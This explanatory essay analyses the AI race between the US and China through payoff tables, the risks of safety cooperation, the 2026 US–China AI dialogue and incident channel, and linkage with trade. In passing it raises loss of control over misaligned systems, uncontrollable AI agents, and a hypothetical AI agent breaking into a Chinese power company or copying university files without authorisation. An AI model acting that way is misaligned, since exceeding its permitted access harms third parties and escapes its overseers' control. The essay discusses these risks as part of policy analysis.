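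### The fear of being dominated

A rival's gains matter much more if they could become permanent. Many supporters of an AI race expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work, to give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A state that held back might then come under a rival's rule, with no chance to correct its mistake.

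Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before answering it. Its supporters assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate the others, that national security depends on who that is, and that some other state is racing or soon will be. They also expect AGI to bring enormous benefits, and to bring them sooner if states race. They argue that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, so a slowdown would also delay safety research. And if AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could grow quickly. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government similarly called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

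The reply uses four sets of payoffs, each differing from the previous one in a single outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | This state races alone | Both race | This state holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
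| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the value of a mutual race because it raises several risks at once. Societies could collapse under a series of disruptions, or hand over so much work to AI that people gradually lost control. These risks add to the loss of control, attacks by rivals and seizures of power that Katzke and Futerman warned of. Solving alignment would remove only the danger from misaligned systems, and the other dangers could arise long after someone had won the race.

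If a race doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. A warning that a system is dangerous is also of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind its rivals if it stopped.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to racing alone because a lead might not bring domination. An AI system might have to be far ahead of its rivals to defeat them. Rivals could also steal the leading model. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, too low to keep out a determined state. A very rapid advance could create a larger lead, but with the greater risk of losing control that Katzke and Futerman described.

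These doubts are reasonable, but some now look weaker than others. Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be entering the early stages of improving itself, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. But forecasts that Chinese developers would match Mythos within a year of its release suggest that rivals can still catch up. A government can feel threatened without being certain either way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the mere belief that an adversary is months from a breakthrough could destabilise international order, because states would act on rumours.

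The first two rows of the table are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, racing and pausing are equally good against a rival that pauses, but racing is better against a rival that races, so a state never does worse by racing. Only the last row is a trust game, with the same numbers as the one introduced at the start.

This result depends on raising the value of a mutual pause from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce risks and build trust. That step is also the easiest to dispute, because a government that expects an agreement to fail has no reason to accept the higher figure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that enforcement would have to be very strong and that few concrete proposals exist. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, but they argue that such certainty is unrealistic and that a state which races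 out of fear may cause its rival to race.

These payoffs leave out the possibility that extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. Including it, as the four-world race model does, could make a mutual race worth less than holding back alone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states act before a rival's lead becomes decisive, by threatening to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction. A state would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and use missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence, but algorithms and chips would keep improving, and eventually developers might not need large data centres. If AI projects also became hard to hack, states could threaten them only with missiles, and a false report about what a rival was training could lead to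 war between nuclear powers.

Such threats would restore a form of reciprocity, but a far more dangerous one than in trade. An arbitrator can limit a retaliatory tariff to the value of lost olive sales, whereas no one could set a similar limit on an attack meant to stop a rival from dominating the world. If a lasting lead is possible, AI cooperation is therefore harder than trade cooperation and different in kind, because retaliation, the usual way of enforcing an agreement, either comes too late or risks a war.

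### When working together helps a rival

Governments also hesitate to cooperate because joint work could itself strengthen the other side. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks:

- Safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- A rival could learn more from the work than its partner does and close the gap.
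- Researchers could reveal other national secrets. To estimate how an AI attack would affect a power grid, for example, they might need to know how the grid works.
- A hostile partner could misuse shared resources or hide a "backdoor", a secret way into a jointly built system.

They then rate these risks for four kinds of research.

| Area of research | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Chances to do harm |
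|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the safer areas, though they don't advise against work on the other two. Verification checks a claim a state has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, so the two sides can agree in advance on what an inspector may learn. The Open Skies Treaty worked this way. It let states photograph one another's territory from the air with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly write down what all sides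 already know.

Evaluations test what a system can do, and a rival can learn from them how to make its own systems do more. Researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step. The instruction helped evaluators measure a model's full ability, and developers later built it into some of their products. Tests for biological or cyber weapons are even more sensitive, because a good test may require secret knowledge of the weapons.

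The ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. A low rating may mean only that cooperation in that area requires little of anyone. Verification could also be harder in practice than the table suggests. A state that helps design a monitoring device could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance, although publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that danger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that mistrust between rivals prevents credible verification altogether.

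States have sometimes judged that making a rival safer was worth the risk. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked. Researchers have been less cautious than governments. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field still had no foreign co-author.

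Trade in sensitive goods raises the same difficulty. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict exports that might help the Soviet military, but they kept selling the Soviet Union grain and other civilian goods. Governments can similarly share some AI safety work and withhold the rest. Deciding what to withhold is harder with AI because safety and capability overlap so much, but that is a difference in degree.

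### Whose interests does caution serve?

A government may accept that a danger exists and still distrust a rival that warns about it. If both countries freeze development, the leader keeps its lead, so the leader has a motive to exaggerate the danger. Beijing also has specific reasons to be suspicious. Bucknall and colleagues describe American export controls on advanced chips as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

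China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to obstruct other countries' AI development. Chinese leaders have also presented safety as a condition for fast progress. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver needs working brakes before pressing the accelerator. That August, the government published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. China might accept safety rules, but a general slowdown would conflict with its plans, especially if the United States proposed it.

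Many in Washington fear that caution would let China catch up. OpenAI has argued that certain American rules, including some on the use of copyrighted material, would hurt the country's chances against China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report. In September 2026 President Trump wrote, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." The New York Times article that Rendall and colleagues cite for his recent remarks also reported his view that a smart president was enough to rein in AI. Officials who think this way have little reason to give up a lead in exchange for a promise from China.

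Words alone do little to settle such doubts. Suppose China thinks it equally likely that Washington sincerely fears a disaster or only wants to protect its lead. A sincere government would certainly propose a freeze, but suppose an insincere one would do so 80% of the time. The proposal would then raise China's confidence that Washington is sincere only from 50% to about 56%. Suppose Washington also halted its largest training run for three months, which a sincere government would do 70% of the time and an insincere one 10%. China's confidence would then rise to about 90%. But supporters of a race consider it too dangerous for Washington to halt first.

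The terms of a limit can also help. A ceiling set somewhat above both countries' current systems would stop the leader first and let the other catch up. That would make the proposal more credible to Beijing, but for the same reason Washington would find it harder to offer.

Trade officials know this kind of suspicion well. In 1989 the European Community stopped importing beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, citing consumers' health, and American ranchers saw the ban as protectionism. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the ban did not rest on a proper assessment of the risk. The Europeans kept it anyway, and the United States imposed tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. Although the dispute continued, WTO rules required the Europeans to produce evidence and exposed them to tariffs for refusing to lift the ban.

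No tribunal can judge whether a government's warnings about AI are sincere, and the nearest substitute is a shared scientific assessment. Bucknall and colleagues point to the interim international report on the safety of advanced AI, published in May 2024 with contributions from 30 countries, including the United States and China. A government can more easily accept that a risk is real if its own scientists helped describe it, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that national interests could distort such reports too.

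### Where rivals might still cooperate

Most of these obstacles also arise in trade, where officials deal with uneven gains, sensitive knowledge and doubtful motives by adjusting terms, excluding some goods and demanding evidence. The possibility of lasting domination has no such remedy, and it makes the other obstacles worse, because a rival's small gain or hidden motive matters more if it could lead to the rival taking control.

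*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts "fragmented coexistence", in which states cooperate on AI where they think the strategic stakes are low, such as on transparency standards, and compete dangerously where they think their survival is at stake. The shared-disaster argument implies almost the opposite, that the greatest dangers give states the strongest reason to cooperate.

The record supports part of the prediction. The Cold War navies agreed more easily on how to avoid collisions than their governments did on how many missiles to keep. But the superpowers did eventually limit their missiles, and in 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, where the stakes are very high. That promise gave up no advantage that either leader is known to have wanted. The stakes may therefore matter less than how much of its lead each government must give up.

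## Bargaining over AI risk or acting in parallel: the US–China talks

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risks since 2024. Their talks provide limited evidence on whether rivals must exchange concessions to cooperate on such risks, because the two governments have so far agreed only on steps that do little or nothing to reduce either side's competitive advantage.

### From Geneva to Washington

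The first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went poorly. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. As a result, the discussion drifted towards politics and trade, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026). China's account, carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, calls the meeting professional and constructive but adds that Beijing objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, so China was raising export controls from the first meeting.

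That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more happened until Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and Bessent said it would produce a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Relations were tense. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale, and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI agent tool.

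The dialogue took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as part of wider consultations on economic and trade issues.

At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promises another exchange by November, while the Chinese text uses "AI" and promises it in November.

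Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report, and the Greek site InfoCom pointed out that the channel had no starting date. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), in mid-November neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

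In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping people in command of them, The Straits Times reported. He had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

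### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's summary promised more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

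Bessent made the most definite claim after the meeting. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people must take part in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not run major military operations by itself, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control only in general terms and named no limits on military systems.

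Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The presidents do not seem to have settled such questions. When reporters asked Trump what minimal safeguards would involve, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Because an army could call almost any arrangement human involvement, an understanding this loose would be hard to break.

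UDN reported that the two sides had set the AI dialogue's November round for the 27th, but it remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day. The Shenzhen summit was evidently not the round itself, because on 24 November the Chinese news group Caixin still described the round as due that month.

### Sharing methods and trading nothing

MacCarthy and Schonander think technical experts from both governments should meet regularly to discuss a short list of risks rather than negotiate. The list includes AI that helps hackers, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and AI whose faulty code or bad advice could cripple critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these dangers and reduces them, and neither would owe the other anything in return.

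MacCarthy and Schonander take this approach from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls it "parallel" discussion and action. Each government would have its own reasons to test its models or restrain its developers, apart from the other's agreement to do the same. Their precedent is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. As they see it, each president already wanted humans to control his country's weapons, so the two sides negotiated only over when and how to say so.

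They would also keep export controls out of the talks. The United States would not offer China better chips in return for limits on Chinese open-source models, or use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. They would not press Beijing over open-source models, because China would see that as an attack on its industry. They also would not discuss Chinese access to models like Mythos, which they consider politically impossible in Washington.

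Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the talks to go further. One of his goals is a set of safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Paul Triolo does not expect arms control, but he thinks the two governments could set up a way to manage crises, with red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, model theft, and use of AI by non-state actors.

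MacCarthy and Schonander think both men expect too much of the next phase. They allow that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, once regular contact has restored some trust. But they also say the two countries should not aim even for shared norms, and a jointly agreed red line would seem to be a shared norm.

McGuire is closer to them than this suggests. He too would keep export controls out of the safety talks. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he also said the modest results of the September summit might be near the limit of what the relationship can bear at present. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder. The three Americans therefore disagree mostly about where the talks should eventually lead.

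Chinese views don't divide along the same lines. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He called the dialogue integral to a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. This ties the dialogue more closely to the rest of US–China relations than MacCarthy and Schonander would like.

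Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, however, shares their view of chips. He told the news agency AFP that leaving chip exports to separate meetings could improve the atmosphere. But two days after Bessent's speech, a China Daily editorial called it contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China.

In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This could lead to a bargain if each government kept its rules only as long as the other did, or to parallel action if each kept them regardless.

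### Which precautions are worth taking alone?

Whether the parallel approach can work depends on the measure. It suits safety testing well, because a government that checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon protects its own people whatever its rival does. The check may delay a release by some weeks, but it may also save the developer from a damaging failure. Sharing test methods is riskier, because a good test can teach a rival about both AI and weapons. If one side stopped sharing, each could still test on its own, so the exchange can fail without making either less careful.

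Human control of nuclear weapons suits the parallel approach even better. No president wants software to launch missiles by mistake, and a short wait for human approval is a small drawback when the alternative might be an accidental nuclear war. Each side has reason to keep humans in control whatever the other does, though it also gains if the other does the same.

The broader promise that Bessent described would be harder for one country to keep alone. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. In a battle between drones, an army that waits for a person to approve each strike could lose to one that doesn't. An army might want human control if its opponent also accepted it, which would make this a trust game, or it might prefer to be the only one without human control, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Liao supports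 clear limits, because commanders under pressure might otherwise come to rely on AI. But he says that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, so neither army can easily judge how much it would gain by accepting limits.

Limits on training or releasing the most capable systems are the least suitable for parallel action. In the race examples, a state pauses alone only if it considers a catastrophe likely and bad enough. Senior American officials don't talk as if they believe this. Bessent said keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to UDN. After returning from Shenzhen, Trump said the two countries could work on safeguards together, but repeated his claim that whoever wins in AI wins, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum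 in ties* (2026). A government with these beliefs would want at least a matching limit from the other side that it could check.

So far the two governments have announced only general promises, meetings and a channel with no published rules yet. This fits MacCarthy and Schonander's view of what is achievable soon. But these steps don't show that cooperation on AI risks can work without bargaining, because neither government has tried to agree on a measure that would require it to give up much. Fearon warned that studies of arms control face the same problem, since governments may never seriously negotiate the agreements that would be hardest to enforce.

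### What a warning costs the sender

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the United States and China might commit to contacting each other about urgent developments between their regular meetings. Such a channel for AI incidents is a bigger commitment than it seems, because a warning mainly helps the government that receives it, while the government that sends it loses something by doing so.

One drawback of reporting is the loss of secrecy. A useful report might reveal what an unreleased model can do or how closely the government watches its own developers, and it could expose an unrepaired flaw. It would also be embarrassing, especially if the rival made it public and used it to persuade other countries not to buy American or Chinese AI.

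A prompt warning also benefits the sender, because it can stop the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company. Reporting it would do the United States 5 units of harm through lost secrets and embarrassment. If the United States stays silent and China finds the intrusion and treats it as an attack, the resulting crisis does the United States 100 units of harm. It should send a warning if it sees more than a 5% chance of that happening. At 10%, the expected harm from silence is 10 units, so a warning is worth sending even if China has never sent one. At 2%, the expected harm is only 2 units, and the United States does better to say nothing.

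Governments acting in parallel would therefore report the accidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway and keep quiet about the rest. Reciprocity can't do much about the hidden ones. China could threaten to withhold its own warnings if the United States concealed an accident, but it would have to find out about the accident before it could carry out the threat. Laws that make companies report incidents, which Triolo considers a first step, would inform the companies' own government but give it no reason to tell the other side.

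The choice of threshold also affects how much the two governments would reveal to each other. According to VOA, Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent copied a few files from a Chinese university and did no damage, the United States would have to report it under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would give officials more practice with the channel, but also more reason to worry about what they were revealing.

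Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government would be unlikely to announce its own attack, but it could use the channel to deny responsibility for someone else's. If criminals in China used AI to attack an American bank, Beijing would want Washington to know quickly that it was not involved. Washington would have little reason to believe this unless Beijing's earlier messages had turned out to be true. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly recommends that the two governments form a habit of talking before an emergency.

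The two militaries are already building such a habit, though slowly. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A separate memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because officials in Washington disagree about it. Unlike the Cold War agreement on naval incidents, the AI channel would need information from private companies, which would have their own reasons to withhold it.

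### Linkage or a shared agenda?

Bessent leads for the US on both AI and trade with China, and the summits have dealt with both. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the September announcement on AI was part of an eight-point consensus that also covered the $30 billion tariff arrangement and a trade council. The two governments also set up a group to discuss barriers to farm trade and a board to discuss investment. In Shenzhen, Trump named farm goods, energy and AI together as areas for more cooperation, according to the Chinese account in 24 Chasa.

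None of this proves issue linkage. Proof would require a government to make its AI commitments conditional on trade, suspend commitments on one issue in response to a breach on the other, or accept worse terms on one to get better terms on the other. AI and trade may share an agenda simply because the same officials were already meeting.

| What happened | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Bessent and He chaired the September AI talks during trade consultations | Shared staff and a shared agenda |
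| The two governments announced the AI dialogue and the tariff arrangement together | A shared agenda, since the announced terms don't make either depend on the other |
| Officials prepared the November AI round within the trade consultations | A practical dependence, because a breakdown in trade talks could delay it |
| China objected to American technology restrictions in Geneva, and Chinese state media did so again in November 2026 | Pressure for linkage, without a stated condition |
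| The United States tightened chip controls days before Shenzhen, and Xi still supported AI cooperation | Evidence against a strict link |

The tightening of chip controls is the most informative case. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced new licence requirements for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through data centres abroad. The rule exempted US-based companies and took effect on the day the presidents met, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

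The same day, Beijing criticised a declaration by the United States and nine partners on protecting AI supply chains, saying AI should not have closed "small circles", according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). If China had made the AI dialogue conditional on access to chips, this would have been an obvious time to suspend it.

But China had other reasons to stay calm. The trade truce would last only until 10 January 2027, and Beijing wanted to prevent further export controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's best option for preventing them. China may therefore have kept the AI talks going partly to protect the wider relationship. If so, trade and AI are linked, though more loosely than if one side had exchanged a safety measure for chips.

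American policy has a similar loose link. Trump reportedly delayed tougher chip limits before his trip, telling reporters that you wouldn't want to "insult China just before you get there". That suggests he adjusted chip policy to suit the summit as a whole, since he didn't mention wanting anything on AI safety in return when he made the remark.

### The case for a wider bargain

Linking two measures can make an agreement possible when each measure alone would leave one side worse off. Suppose that requiring developers to test open-source models before release would benefit the United States by 4 units and harm China by 2, while loosening chip controls would benefit China by 5 and harm the United States by 3. China would reject the first measure alone and the United States would reject the second, but both would gain from the package, the United States by 1 and China by 3. Trade negotiators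 build packages this way, and the fund that helped poorer countries comply with the ozone treaty worked on a similar principle.

Linking an AI agreement to a trade deal can also supply the threat of retaliation that the AI agreement lacks. In the tariff example at the start, a government with a discount factor of 0.8 gets 15 from steady cooperation and 9 from cheating. Suppose it could gain 4 by breaking an AI agreement, and its partner had no way to respond within AI. On its own, the AI agreement would fail. If a breach would also end the tariff deal, a government that cheated on both would get 9 + 4 = 13, which is less than 15, so it would keep both.

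But if breaking the AI agreement were worth 7, cheating on both would bring 16, and linkage would destroy the tariff deal as well. Trade might therefore support rules on testing or reporting, where cheating brings modest gains, but it could hardly support a limit if breaking it might bring a lasting lead. Linkage would also support less if the governments thought the trade truce might soon lapse. If their discount factor fell to 0.6, cooperation on tariffs would be worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, leaving a margin of only 1 to support anything else.

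### The case against, and the trouble with chips

The usual objection to linking the AI talks to trade is that a trade quarrel could stop them. Suppose the AI dialogue has a 90% chance of lasting another year on its own and the trade truce has a 70% chance. If the failure of either would end both, and the two risks are independent, the dialogue's chance of survival falls to 63%. The danger is real, as China declined to continue nuclear talks over American arms transfers to Taiwan. Linkage would do more damage to an incident channel than to most agreements, because such a channel is most useful when relations are bad.

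A president may also be unable to keep his side of a bargain over chips. According to a UA.News summary of a South China Morning Post report, members of Congress planned to use the annual defence bill to increase oversight of licences for chip exports to China, track the licensed chips and stop Chinese companies from using restricted ones through cloud services. Beijing would have to consider whether Congress might reverse what Trump promised.

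The chips that Washington is willing to sell may not win many concessions from Beijing either. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, because it was developing its own chips. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. Beijing would probably concede more for the best chips now, but those would also help it catch up with American developers.

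Offering chips in exchange for safety measures has a further drawback. Advanced chips give the buyer more computing power for the systems that the agreement is supposed to make safer, so the United States could increase the risk it was trying to reduce. Cutting tariffs on soybeans to secure the same agreement would not make AI more dangerous.

But keeping chips out of the talks favors the United States, because it leaves the American controls in place. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. China could therefore see the parallel approach as a bargain already settled in the United States' favor.

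Trade concessions would avoid some of these problems. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. Washington could go further and offer lower tariffs in return for inspections or stricter testing. Lower tariffs would not give China any extra computing power. But the $30 billion tariff arrangement already offers each side tariff cuts in return for its own, with no published condition on AI.
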